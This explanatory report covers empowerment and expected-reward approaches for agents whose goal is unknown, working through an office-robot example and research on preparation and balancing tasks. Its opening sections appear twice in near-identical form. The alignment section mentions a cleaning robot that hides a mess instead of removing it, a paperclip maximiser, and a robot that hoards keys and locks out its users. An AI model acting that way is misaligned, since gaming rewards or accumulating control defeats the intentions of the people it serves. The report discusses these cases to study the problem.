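# Empowerment and Intrinsic Motivation When an Agent's Goal Is Unknown

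## Acting before the goal is known

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, partly to give robots and programs something to pursue when nobody has built a task into them. Under their proposal, an agent without a task should go where its empowerment is highest, which keeps its options open. The main alternative comes from ordinary decision theory, where the agent lists the tasks it might be given, assigns each a probability, and acts to maximize its expected reward across them.

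Suppose a service robot in an office building starts up at five in the morning, and the staff who will give it orders arrive at eight. In the meantime, it could recharge, find out which doors open, wash the cups, collect the keys to every room, or stand still. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) points out that household robots will often have gaps like this because nobody uses them round the clock. Software has such gaps too. ProAct, the assistant described in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), uses pauses in a conversation to predict what its user will ask next and gather material for the answer. It then delivers the material at once, queues it, or stores it silently.

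People have little trouble choosing before they know their goal. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open and without comparing the lives they might lead with and without it. Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on a stand-in for long-run usefulness, which they call preparedness, and propose empowerment as a way to measure it.

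### States, actions, rewards and bits

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from rewards, the standard way to describe the robot's problem is as a Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024) explains at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state describes everything about the present that matters for what comes next. If the building is a corridor with three rooms off it (a kitchen, a storeroom and a lobby) and only the robot's position matters, there are four states. The actions are to stay put or to go through a door. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, for each state and action. For example, if the storeroom door sticks, trying to enter from the corridor might work with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1.

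A reward function gives each state a number that measures how good the state is for the task. If the task is to make coffee, the kitchen scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0. In this report, "the goal" means a reward function. This is a simplification, since some goals depend on more than the present state. Murphy gives the example of an order to shear a sheep in the video game Minecraft, where one snapshot may not show whether the player has done it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy for making coffee is to stay in the kitchen, go to the kitchen from the corridor, and go to the corridor from any other room.

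Most work also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17, so the agent prefers the shorter route. We can also interpret γ as the probability of continuing, so that the agent plans as though there were a probability of 1 − γ, here one in a hundred, that everything stops at the next step.

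The other half of the vocabulary comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the entropy of a fair coin as 1 bit and that of a variable with ten equally likely outcomes as about 3.32 bits. Suppose the robot's records suggest probabilities of 0.5 that the morning's job will be in the kitchen, 0.3 in the storeroom and 0.2 in the lobby. Such a distribution over possible reward functions is called a goal prior. This one has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, slightly less than the 1.58 bits for three equally likely jobs.

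Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear once you know another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that Y still has when X is known. Let the robot choose between turning left and turning right with equal chances. If its turns always work, its final position has 1 bit of entropy and none remains once you know the action, so the mutual information between action and position is 1 bit. If the wheels slip so badly that the robot ends up on either side at random, its position still has 1 bit of entropy, but the mutual information is 0. If one turn in ten goes wrong, it is about 0.53 bits. The slipping robot has plenty of different futures and no say in which one it gets, which is why empowerment builds on mutual information and not on entropy alone.

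### Four kinds of unknown goal

"The goal is unknown" can describe at least four situations, and the sensible thing to do differs between them.

The office robot faces the mildest case, in which someone will reveal the goal later. Suppose the order comes at eight and leaves time for one move. The robot does better to wait in the corridor than in the kitchen. From the corridor it can reach any of the three rooms, though it gets through the sticking door only 90% of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.97. From the kitchen it succeeds only if the job is there, which has probability 0.5.

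Now suppose that the robot never receives the order, but still only one of the three jobs counts. The corridor scores 0 under all three reward functions, so a robot that stays there is certain to fail. The kitchen is the best place to be, because it scores 1 with probability 0.5. Since the robot never gets any clue about the goal, it has to use a single policy for all three, and it can replace the three reward functions with their average, which is 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the storeroom and 0.2 for the lobby. An agent that maximises expected reward can therefore treat a goal that is never revealed as a known goal, and it gains from keeping its options open only if it will later learn something about which one to take.

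Roboticists have studied the case of later revelation under the name of preparation. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, define it as the search for the state with the lowest expected cost of completing the next task:

s* = argmin over s of Σ P(τ) V(τ, s)

Here P(τ) is the probability that the next task is τ, and V(τ, s) is the cost of doing τ from state s. This is a small version of the expected-reward answer, with costs in place of rewards. Computing the sum in a new building is usually too slow, so a neural network trained beforehand estimates it. In a simulated world of movable blocks, with 20 to 25 possible tasks in each environment, preparation cut the overall cost by 11%.

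In *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024) applied the method to simulated homes and a simulated restaurant, running 500 sequences of tasks. For a planner that treats every task in isolation, preparing during idle time reduced the cost per task from 260.1 to 155.7 in the homes and from 1139.1 to 727.9 in the restaurant. Planning ahead during the tasks, without preparation, reduced the cost in the homes only to 246.1, so nearly all of the saving there came from using the idle time.

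Two features of the set-up make these figures look better than they otherwise would. The formula doesn't count the work of preparing, which is reasonable for a robot that would otherwise be idle, but less so for one that drains its battery or wakes the household. The training data also came from the true distribution of tasks, so the experiments measure the benefit of a good goal prior but don't test the effect of a wrong one. Neither study tried empowerment as an alternative.

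Goals can also change without warning. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that the staff change the robot's job without telling it. After 69 steps, the probability that the original job still stands is about one half. Even a robot that once knew its goal for certain then has some reason to stay near the corridor, provided it can notice the change, for instance because its rewards stop. Many models of hidden goals leave out such changes. In what Murphy calls a contextual decision process, for example, the rewards depend on a hidden parameter that stays fixed. The preparation studies also leave them out, because their robots receive many tasks in a row but each new task is announced, which repeats the case of later revelation.

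Finally, the goal may belong to someone else. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) models a robot built to help one person, who acts on one of N possible goals. The robot sees the state of the world but not the goal. Because the person knows the goal, their behaviour can carry information about it. It also matters whose abilities count, because a robot that gathers every key in a building prepares itself very well but locks out the people it works for.

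The same conflict appears between machines. In *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026), a cleaning robot clears a table fastest by putting a dirty bowl on the nearest counter. The bowl is then in everyone's way, and the cooking robot, which cannot wash it, has to ask for help before using it. Having each robot prepare only for its own next task does not fully solve this problem. When each robot also considered the others' expected costs, the total cost fell by a further 4.5% in a home with two robots and 6.7% in a restaurant with three.

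These situations overlap in practice. The office robot, for example, will get its orders at eight, the orders will express what the staff want, and the staff may change their minds by nine.

### Not knowing the goal and not knowing the world

So far the robot has known its building, including how often the storeroom door sticks. An agent may instead know its goal exactly but not how to reach it, or know neither. These problems need different remedies, because if the robot explores more, it will learn which doors open, but it won't learn what the staff will want unless the building contains clues to that.

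Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor what its goal is. The agent first explores the environment without rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary, and must plan without gathering more data. Their algorithm learns policies for reaching every state that the agent can reach with more than negligible probability, runs those policies to collect data, and estimates the transition probabilities from the data. It can then compute a nearly optimal policy for each of any number of reward functions.

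The guarantee can require much more exploration than learning with a known reward function. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in reward. With a known reward function, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as SAH²/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that without one, it grows in the worst case at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², which is larger by a factor of S. In an environment with a hundred states, that means about a hundred times as much exploration.

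This result does not solve the robot's problem at five in the morning, because every episode in the model begins afresh from a starting state, so nothing the agent does while exploring can harm it later. It can walk into a dead end, learn that it is one, and start again. The office robot cannot start again. If it locks itself in the storeroom at six, it will still be there at eight, however much it has learned. Empowerment and expected reward are both ways of choosing which state to be in when the goal arrives, and that choice does not arise in the model because the world resets.

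Empowerment largely assumes that an agent already knows how its world works. Salge and colleagues describe it as a way to pick out preferred states once an agent knows its local dynamics, and they add that it gives an agent with high empowerment and little knowledge of its surroundings no reason to explore. *Active Inference* (2026) separates "objective" empowerment, computed from the true transition probabilities, from "subjective" empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about them, which may be wrong. If a robot believes its badge opens the storeroom but the card reader is dead, its subjective empowerment is higher than its objective empowerment.

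### Intrinsic and task-given reward

An agent with no task can still have a reward. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it and not for a separate result. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) starts from this definition, which comes from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. For machines, Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if one can compute it from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. An example is a bonus of 1/√N for entering a room for the Nth time, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth, whatever the room contains. A task-given reward, such as a point for every clean cup, depends on what somebody wants done.

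A programmer, not the machine, chose the intrinsic bonus for new rooms, just as a programmer chose the point for clean cups. Salge and colleagues compare intrinsic drives to pain. A burned animal moves away because it feels pain, without working out how fire affects its chances of survival. Animals evolved to feel pain in situations where avoiding it usually helps them survive. An intrinsic reward likewise stands in for something too distant or too hard to calculate, and it is useful only to the extent that pursuing it helps achieve that thing.

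Murphy sorts these rewards into two families. Knowledge-based rewards, which include curiosity, reward an agent for learning about its environment, while competence-based ones reward it for mastering skills or reaching goals that it sets itself. Empowerment is competence-based. Expected reward under a goal prior fits in neither family because it consists entirely of task-given rewards, each weighted by the probability that its task is the agent's actual task. It can't be computed without some estimate of which tasks are likely.

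### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend, and one of its oldest difficulties is that a written reward function rarely captures the intention. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cleaning robot that is rewarded for rooms that look clean and hides a mess instead of removing it. Murphy repeats Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a factory for them. A designer who knows these examples may hope to leave the goal out. If the machine only keeps itself capable and ready until people say what they want, it seems to have no wrong goal to pursue.

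I think this hope deserves a hearing, but there are some obvious reasons for caution.

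## Acting before the goal is known

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, partly to give robots and programs something to pursue when nobody has given them a task. They proposed that an agent without a task should keep its options open by going where its empowerment is highest. The main alternative, from ordinary decision theory, is to list the tasks that might come, assign each a probability, and act to maximize expected reward across them.

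Suppose someone switches on a service robot in an office building at five in the morning, and the staff who will give it orders arrive at eight. It could recharge, find out which doors open, wash the cups, collect the keys to every room, or stand still. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) points out that household robots will often have idle periods like this, because nobody uses them round the clock. Software has them too. ProAct, the assistant in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), uses pauses in a conversation to predict what its user will need next and gather material for it, which it then delivers at once, queues or silently stores.

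People make such choices easily. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on what the paper calls preparedness, a stand-in for long-run usefulness, and they propose empowerment as a way to measure preparedness.

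### States, actions, rewards and bits

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from rewards, has a standard way to describe the robot's problem, called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains it at length. A state describes everything about the present that matters for what comes next. If the building is a corridor with three rooms off it (a kitchen, a storeroom and a lobby) and only the robot's position matters, there are four states. The actions are to stay put or to go through a door. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, if the storeroom door sticks, trying to enter from the corridor might work with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1.

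A reward function gives each state a number that measures how good the state is for the task. If the task is to make coffee, the kitchen scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0. From here on, "the goal" means a reward function. This is a simplification, since some goals depend on more than the present state. Murphy gives the example of an order to shear a sheep in the video game Minecraft, where a single snapshot may not be enough to tell whether the player has done it. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The best policy for making coffee is to stay in the kitchen if already there, go to the kitchen from the corridor, and go to the corridor from any other room.

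Most work also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the shorter route. One can also interpret γ as the probability of continuing, so that the agent plans as though everything had a 1 − γ chance, here one in a hundred, of stopping at the next step.

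The other half of the vocabulary comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calculates that a variable with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with ten has about 3.32 bits. Suppose that, based on the robot's records, the morning's job will be in the kitchen with probability 0.5, in the storeroom with probability 0.3 and in the lobby with probability 0.2. A distribution like this over possible reward functions is a goal prior. This one has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, slightly below the 1.58 bits for three equally likely jobs.

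Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear once you know another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that Y still has once you know X. Let the robot choose between turning left and turning right with equal chances. If its turns always work, its final position has 1 bit of entropy and none remains once you know the action, so the mutual information between action and position is 1 bit. If the wheels slip so badly that the robot ends up on either side at random, its position still has 1 bit of entropy, but the mutual information is 0. If one turn in ten goes wrong, it is about 0.53 bits. The slipping robot has more than one possible future and no say in which one it gets, which is why empowerment builds on mutual information and not on entropy alone.

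### Four kinds of unknown goal

"The goal is unknown" can describe at least four situations, and the sensible thing to do differs between them.

The office robot is in the mildest case, where someone will reveal the goal later. Suppose the order comes at eight and leaves time for one move. A robot waiting in the corridor can reach any of the three rooms, though the sticking door sometimes stops it, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.97. A robot waiting in the kitchen succeeds only if the job is there, which has probability 0.5, so the corridor is the better place to wait.

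Now suppose that the order never comes, but that one of the three jobs is still the goal. A robot that stays in the corridor is certain to fail, because the corridor scores 0 under all three reward functions. Since the robot never gets a clue, it must use the same policy whatever the goal is. It can replace the three reward functions with their probability-weighted average, which scores the kitchen 0.5, the storeroom 0.3 and the lobby 0.2, so the kitchen is the best place to be. An agent that maximises expected reward can therefore treat a goal it will never learn as a single known goal. Keeping options open helps only if the agent will later learn more about which option to take.

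Roboticists have studied the case of later revelation under the name of preparation. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, define it as the search for the state with the lowest expected cost of completing the next task:

s* = argmin over s of Σ P(τ) V(τ, s)

Here P(τ) is the probability that the next task is τ, and V(τ, s) is the cost of doing τ from state s. This is the expected-reward answer on a small scale, with costs in place of rewards. Computing the sum on the spot is often too slow, so a neural network trained beforehand estimates it. In a simulated world of movable blocks, with 20 to 25 possible tasks in each environment, preparation cut the overall cost by 11%.

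*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) applied the method to simulated homes and a simulated restaurant, averaging results over 500 sequences of tasks. In the homes, a planner that treats each task in isolation had an average cost of 260.1 units per task, which fell to 155.7 with the same planner after a period of preparation. In the restaurant, preparation reduced the cost from 1139.1 to 727.9. Planning ahead during the tasks, without preparation, reduced the cost in the homes only to 246.1, so nearly all of the saving there came from preparing during idle time.

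These results might be less favorable in other settings, for two reasons. The formula leaves out the effort of preparing, which is reasonable for a robot that would otherwise stand idle but less reasonable for one that runs down its battery or wakes the household. The training data also came from the true distribution of tasks, so the experiments measure the benefit of a good goal prior but don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. Neither study tested empowerment as an alternative.

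Goals can also change without warning. Suppose that at every step there is a one in a hundred chance that the staff change the robot's job without telling it. After 69 steps, the probability that the original job still stands is about one half. Even a robot that once knew its goal then has some reason to stay near the corridor, provided it can notice the change, for instance because its rewards stop. Some models of hidden goals leave out such changes. In what Murphy calls a contextual decision process, the rewards depend on a hidden parameter that stays fixed. The preparation studies also leave them out, because their robots receive many tasks in a row but each task is announced, which makes them repeated cases of later revelation.

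The unknown goal may instead belong to someone else. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) models a robot whose purpose is to help one person, who has one of N possible goals. The robot sees the state of the world but not the goal. The person knows the goal and acts on it, so their behaviour can carry information about it. It also matters whether the robot increases its own abilities or the person's. A robot that gathers every key in a building has prepared itself well, but it has locked out the people it works for.

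The same conflict appears between machines. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that clears a table fastest by putting the dirty bowl on the nearest counter. The bowl is then in everyone's way, and the cooking robot, which cannot wash dishes, has to ask for help before using it. Having each robot prepare only for its own next task only partly solves the problem. When each robot also counted the others' expected costs, the total cost fell by a further 4.5% in a home with two robots and 6.7% in a restaurant with three.

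These situations overlap in practice. The staff will give the office robot its orders at eight, based on what they want, and may change their minds by nine.

### Not knowing the goal and not knowing the world

So far the robot has known its building, including how often the storeroom door sticks, but not its goal. An agent may instead know its goal exactly but not how to reach it, or it may know neither. These problems have different remedies. By exploring more, the robot will learn which doors open, but it won't learn what the staff will want unless the building contains clues to that.

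Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that starts out knowing neither its environment nor its goal. In an exploration phase, it moves through the environment without receiving rewards. In a planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary to be difficult, and can gather no more data. Their algorithm first learns policies for reaching every state that the agent can reach with more than a negligible probability. It then runs those policies to collect data and estimates the transition probabilities from the data. With these estimates, it can compute a nearly optimal policy for each of any number of reward functions.

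The guarantee can require more exploration than learning with a known reward function. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in reward. With a known reward function, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as SAH²/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that without one, it grows in the worst case at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², which is larger by a factor of S. In an environment with a hundred states, that means about a hundred times as much exploration.

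This result assumes that every episode begins afresh from a starting state, so nothing the agent does while exploring can harm it later. It can walk into a dead end, learn that it is one, and start again. The office robot cannot start again. If it locks itself in the storeroom at six in the morning, it will still be there at eight, even if it has learned how the lock works. The result therefore does not solve the robot's problem, which is to choose what state to be in when the goal arrives. Empowerment and expected reward are both meant to answer that question, but it does not come up when the world resets.

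Empowerment largely presupposes knowledge of the world. Salge and colleagues describe it as a way to identify preferred states once an agent knows its local dynamics, and they add that an agent with high empowerment counts as well off by this measure even if it knows little about its surroundings. The calculation can also rest on mistaken beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes "objective" empowerment, computed from the true transition probabilities, from "subjective" empowerment, computed from what the agent believes them to be. If a robot believes its badge opens the storeroom but the card reader is broken, its subjective empowerment is higher than its objective empowerment.

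### Intrinsic and task-given reward

An agent with no task can still have a reward. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes Ryan and Deci, who define intrinsic motivation in psychology as doing something for the satisfaction of doing it and not for a separate result. For machines, Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if one can compute it from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. One example is a bonus of 1/√N for entering a room for the Nth time, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth, whatever the room contains. A task-given reward, such as a point for every clean cup, depends on what somebody wants done.

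A programmer, not the machine, chose the intrinsic bonus for new rooms, just as a programmer chose the point for clean cups. Salge and colleagues compare intrinsic drives to pain. A burned animal does not work out how fire will affect its chances of survival. It feels pain and moves away, which usually helps it survive because its pain response evolved that way. An intrinsic reward likewise stands in for something too distant or too hard to calculate, and it is useful only to the extent that pursuing the reward also serves that larger aim.

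Murphy divides intrinsic rewards into two families: knowledge-based rewards, such as curiosity, are given for learning about the environment, and competence-based rewards are given for mastering skills or reaching new goals. Empowerment is competence-based. Expected reward under a goal prior fits neither family because it consists entirely of task-given rewards, each weighted by the probability that its task is the actual one. An agent can't compute it without some estimate of which tasks are likely.

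### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend, and a persistent difficulty is that a written reward function may not capture that intention. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk et al., 2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. Murphy repeats Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a factory for them. A designer who knows these examples may hope to avoid the problem by leaving the goal out. A machine that only keeps itself capable and ready until people say what they want seems to have no wrong goal to pursue.

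A designer who leaves out the goal still has to decide what counts as a state. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its control over states defined by others may specialise in the quirks of those definitions. If the office robot's states include the position of every pen in the stationery cupboard, the robot gains empowerment from being able to rearrange the pens.

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks control directly and has no further aim that might be satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from the finding that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, which is a reason to measure it. They study empowerment alongside two other measures and do not claim that any of them is a safe objective on its own.

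It is also unclear how useful such an agent would be. Salge and colleagues concede that an empowerment maximiser will not seek the state somebody wants unless that state is highly empowered, and they leave open when the method would help with "a later to be specified task". Maximising expected reward addresses this objection by taking the likely tasks into account from the start. But a designer who could not specify the right goal must still list possible goals that include it and assign each a probability, and any goal missing from the list gets no weight.

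## Empowerment: control measured in bits

Empowerment doesn't require a list of possible goals. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a quantity that any creature or machine could usefully increase, so that designers wouldn't have to invent and adjust a new utility function for each system and task. Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature within limits, partly solves this problem for living things. But the right variables differ between species, and the regulation of each had to evolve separately.

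A second paper that the three published that year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, looks for what such variables have in common. A bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and can reach more places to reproduce. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money has more opportunities. Sugar, status and money each matter because of what they allow the individual to do. Players of the board game Othello similarly found that, other things being equal, the player with more available moves, or greater "mobility", is better off.

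Outside board games, counting moves is not enough to measure an agent's control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues borrowed a measure from information theory. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent, the environment as a noisy channel, and the agent's later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could send to its own future sensors by acting.

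### The formula

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state and A is the sequence of the agent's next h actions, where h is the horizon. The distribution p(a) gives each possible sequence a probability. S′ is the state, or sensor reading, that follows the last action. The mutual information between A and S′, for an agent starting in s, is

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) Σ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s)]

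The first sum runs over action sequences and the second over resulting states. The numerator is the probability of reaching s′ with sequence a, and the denominator is the probability of reaching s′ when the sequence is drawn from p(a). "Max" means we use the p(a) that gives the largest result, which is the channel capacity. We use that distribution only to calculate empowerment, and the agent never has to act on it.

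When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying put, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With h steps in the open, the agent can reach 2h² + 2h + 1 cells, which is 13 for two steps and 61 for five.

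When there is noise, different actions can lead to the same outcome. The robot that chooses between left and right but goes the wrong way one time in ten has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, the value calculated earlier for equally likely turns. The situation is symmetrical, so no other distribution over the two choices gives a higher value.

In other cases, treating all actions as equally likely can greatly underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all hundred are equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose between two outcomes, so the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the last action has a probability of one half.

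### Finding the maximum

The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. It needs the transition probabilities and works as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. (Any starting distribution works if it contains no zeros, since the algorithm cannot raise a probability from zero.)
2. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s)], which measures how much its outcomes stand out from the average.
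3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate d(a) and estimate empowerment as Σ p(a) d(a). Repeat from step 3 until the estimate hardly changes.

In the hundred-action example, one round is enough. The odd action has d = log₂ 100 and the others have d = log₂ (100/99), so after step 3 the odd action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest.

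The office robot takes a little longer. From the corridor, it can stay, enter the kitchen, enter the lobby, or try the storeroom door, which sticks one time in ten. Each action starts with probability 0.25. Entering the kitchen or the lobby has d = 2. Staying has d = 1.86, because a failed attempt on the storeroom also leaves the robot in the corridor, and trying the storeroom has d = 1.65. After one round, the probabilities are 0.271 each for the kitchen and lobby, 0.246 for staying and 0.213 for the storeroom. They settle near 0.27, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21, which gives an empowerment of 1.89 bits, compared with 2 bits if the door never stuck.

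The computation is difficult because the algorithm has to compare the outcomes of every possible sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 125 sequences over three steps and almost ten million over ten.

### What the definition builds in

Only differences that the agent can both cause and perceive raise its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a box in an open grid and a horizon of five steps. Without the box, the agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A box that it cannot move blocks some paths and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 nearby. A box that it can push and see raises the figure to as much as 7.79, or about 221 outcomes, because the agent can now reach the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, its empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere, even though its pushes still move the box. The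 choice of sensors therefore affects where an agent that maximizes empowerment will go.

Noise lowers empowerment, as the robot with slipping wheels showed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a television showing static. An agent that sought only variety might watch it forever, but the static adds nothing to empowerment unless the agent controls the pixels.

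Not knowing the present state can also lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose that turning left leads to the kitchen in one corridor and to the lobby in another, and turning right does the reverse. A robot that knows which corridor it is in has 1 bit of control over where it ends up, but one that considers both corridors equally likely has none, because either turn is as likely to lead to the kitchen as to the lobby. Salge and colleagues report a general proof that knowing more about the context never reduces an agent's average empowerment.

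The original definition is also "open loop", meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and cannot react to what happens along the way. For example, a lift might have two buttons whose functions swap at random before each ride, and a display inside that shows which is which. If we measure only the final floor, a robot that must choose its button before entering has an empowerment of 0 bits, while one that can read the display first has 1 bit.

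Salge and colleagues left such feedback out because it makes the calculation much harder and they expected it to make little difference in most settings. Some recent work includes it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on everything that has happened so far, using directed information, a version of mutual information. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) replaces action sequences with policies that respond to the state, and measures how much the choice of policy reveals about states many steps later. I think closed-loop empowerment is the better measure for an agent that can observe as it acts, since open-loop empowerment can make a manageable situation look hopeless.

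Finally, empowerment depends on the chosen horizon. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a closet with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a very long horizon, an agent in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and describe the right level of power and perception as an open research question.

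Between these extremes, empowerment can help an agent that is waiting for a task. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close, on average, to all the other cells. Jung and colleagues conclude that a high-empowerment cell is approximately the best place to wait for a randomly chosen destination, and compare waiting there to a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows theoretically that empowered states are central and that, in discrete settings, agents can adapt from them to later tasks. A high-empowerment state can still be a poor place to wait when something important lies just beyond the agent's horizon, such as a box six steps away when the agent looks five steps ahead.

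### From a score to behaviour

Empowerment gives each state a number but doesn't specify an action. The simplest rule is greedy, choosing the action with the highest expected empowerment after one step:

a* = argmax over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) E(s′)

In the kitchen, the office robot has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. It can stay there or move to the corridor, where it has 1.89 bits. It moves to the corridor and stays, because it would have only 1 bit in any of the rooms. The corridor is also where it should wait for an order that leaves time for one move, but the robot chose it without using the probabilities of the three jobs.

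A greedy agent in a maze can stop at a cell with more empowerment than its neighbours but less than a cell further away. The agent can instead treat empowerment as a reward and plan to collect as much of it as possible over time, which may justify crossing a region of low empowerment to reach one of high empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains a policy on such a reward.

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as potential control, so an agent can have a lot of it while doing nothing. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top, where it has the most options. Some later methods instead reward an agent for using the control it has, by measuring the mutual information between states and the actions its current policy takes. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* calls it effective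 empowerment.

### Pendulums, bicycles and handstands

The best-known early results come from balancing problems. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. They gave the agent the equations of motion but no task, and it chose actions greedily using three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. Its path nearly matched the one they calculated for an agent whose goal was to reach the top as fast as possible.

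In a second simulation, the same rule kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does, so falling reduces the agent's empowerment to zero, and the agent avoids it. Many of the failures started from positions no rider could have recovered from.

The third was the acrobot, a two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips. With five-step empowerment, it swung up into a handstand and held it. This result is less impressive because the researchers had given the agent a "balance" action designed for the handstand. They also chose the horizon and the amount of simulated noise for each problem by trial and error.

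In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves. It reached steady performance in 3 episodes, while RMAX, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that was given the goal, took 23 to 165, depending on how finely the researchers divided the state space. RMAX eventually performed somewhat better. The comparison is uneven because RMAX also had to learn the cost function, and its grid couldn't generalise from one cell to the next as the empowerment agent's smoother statistical model could.

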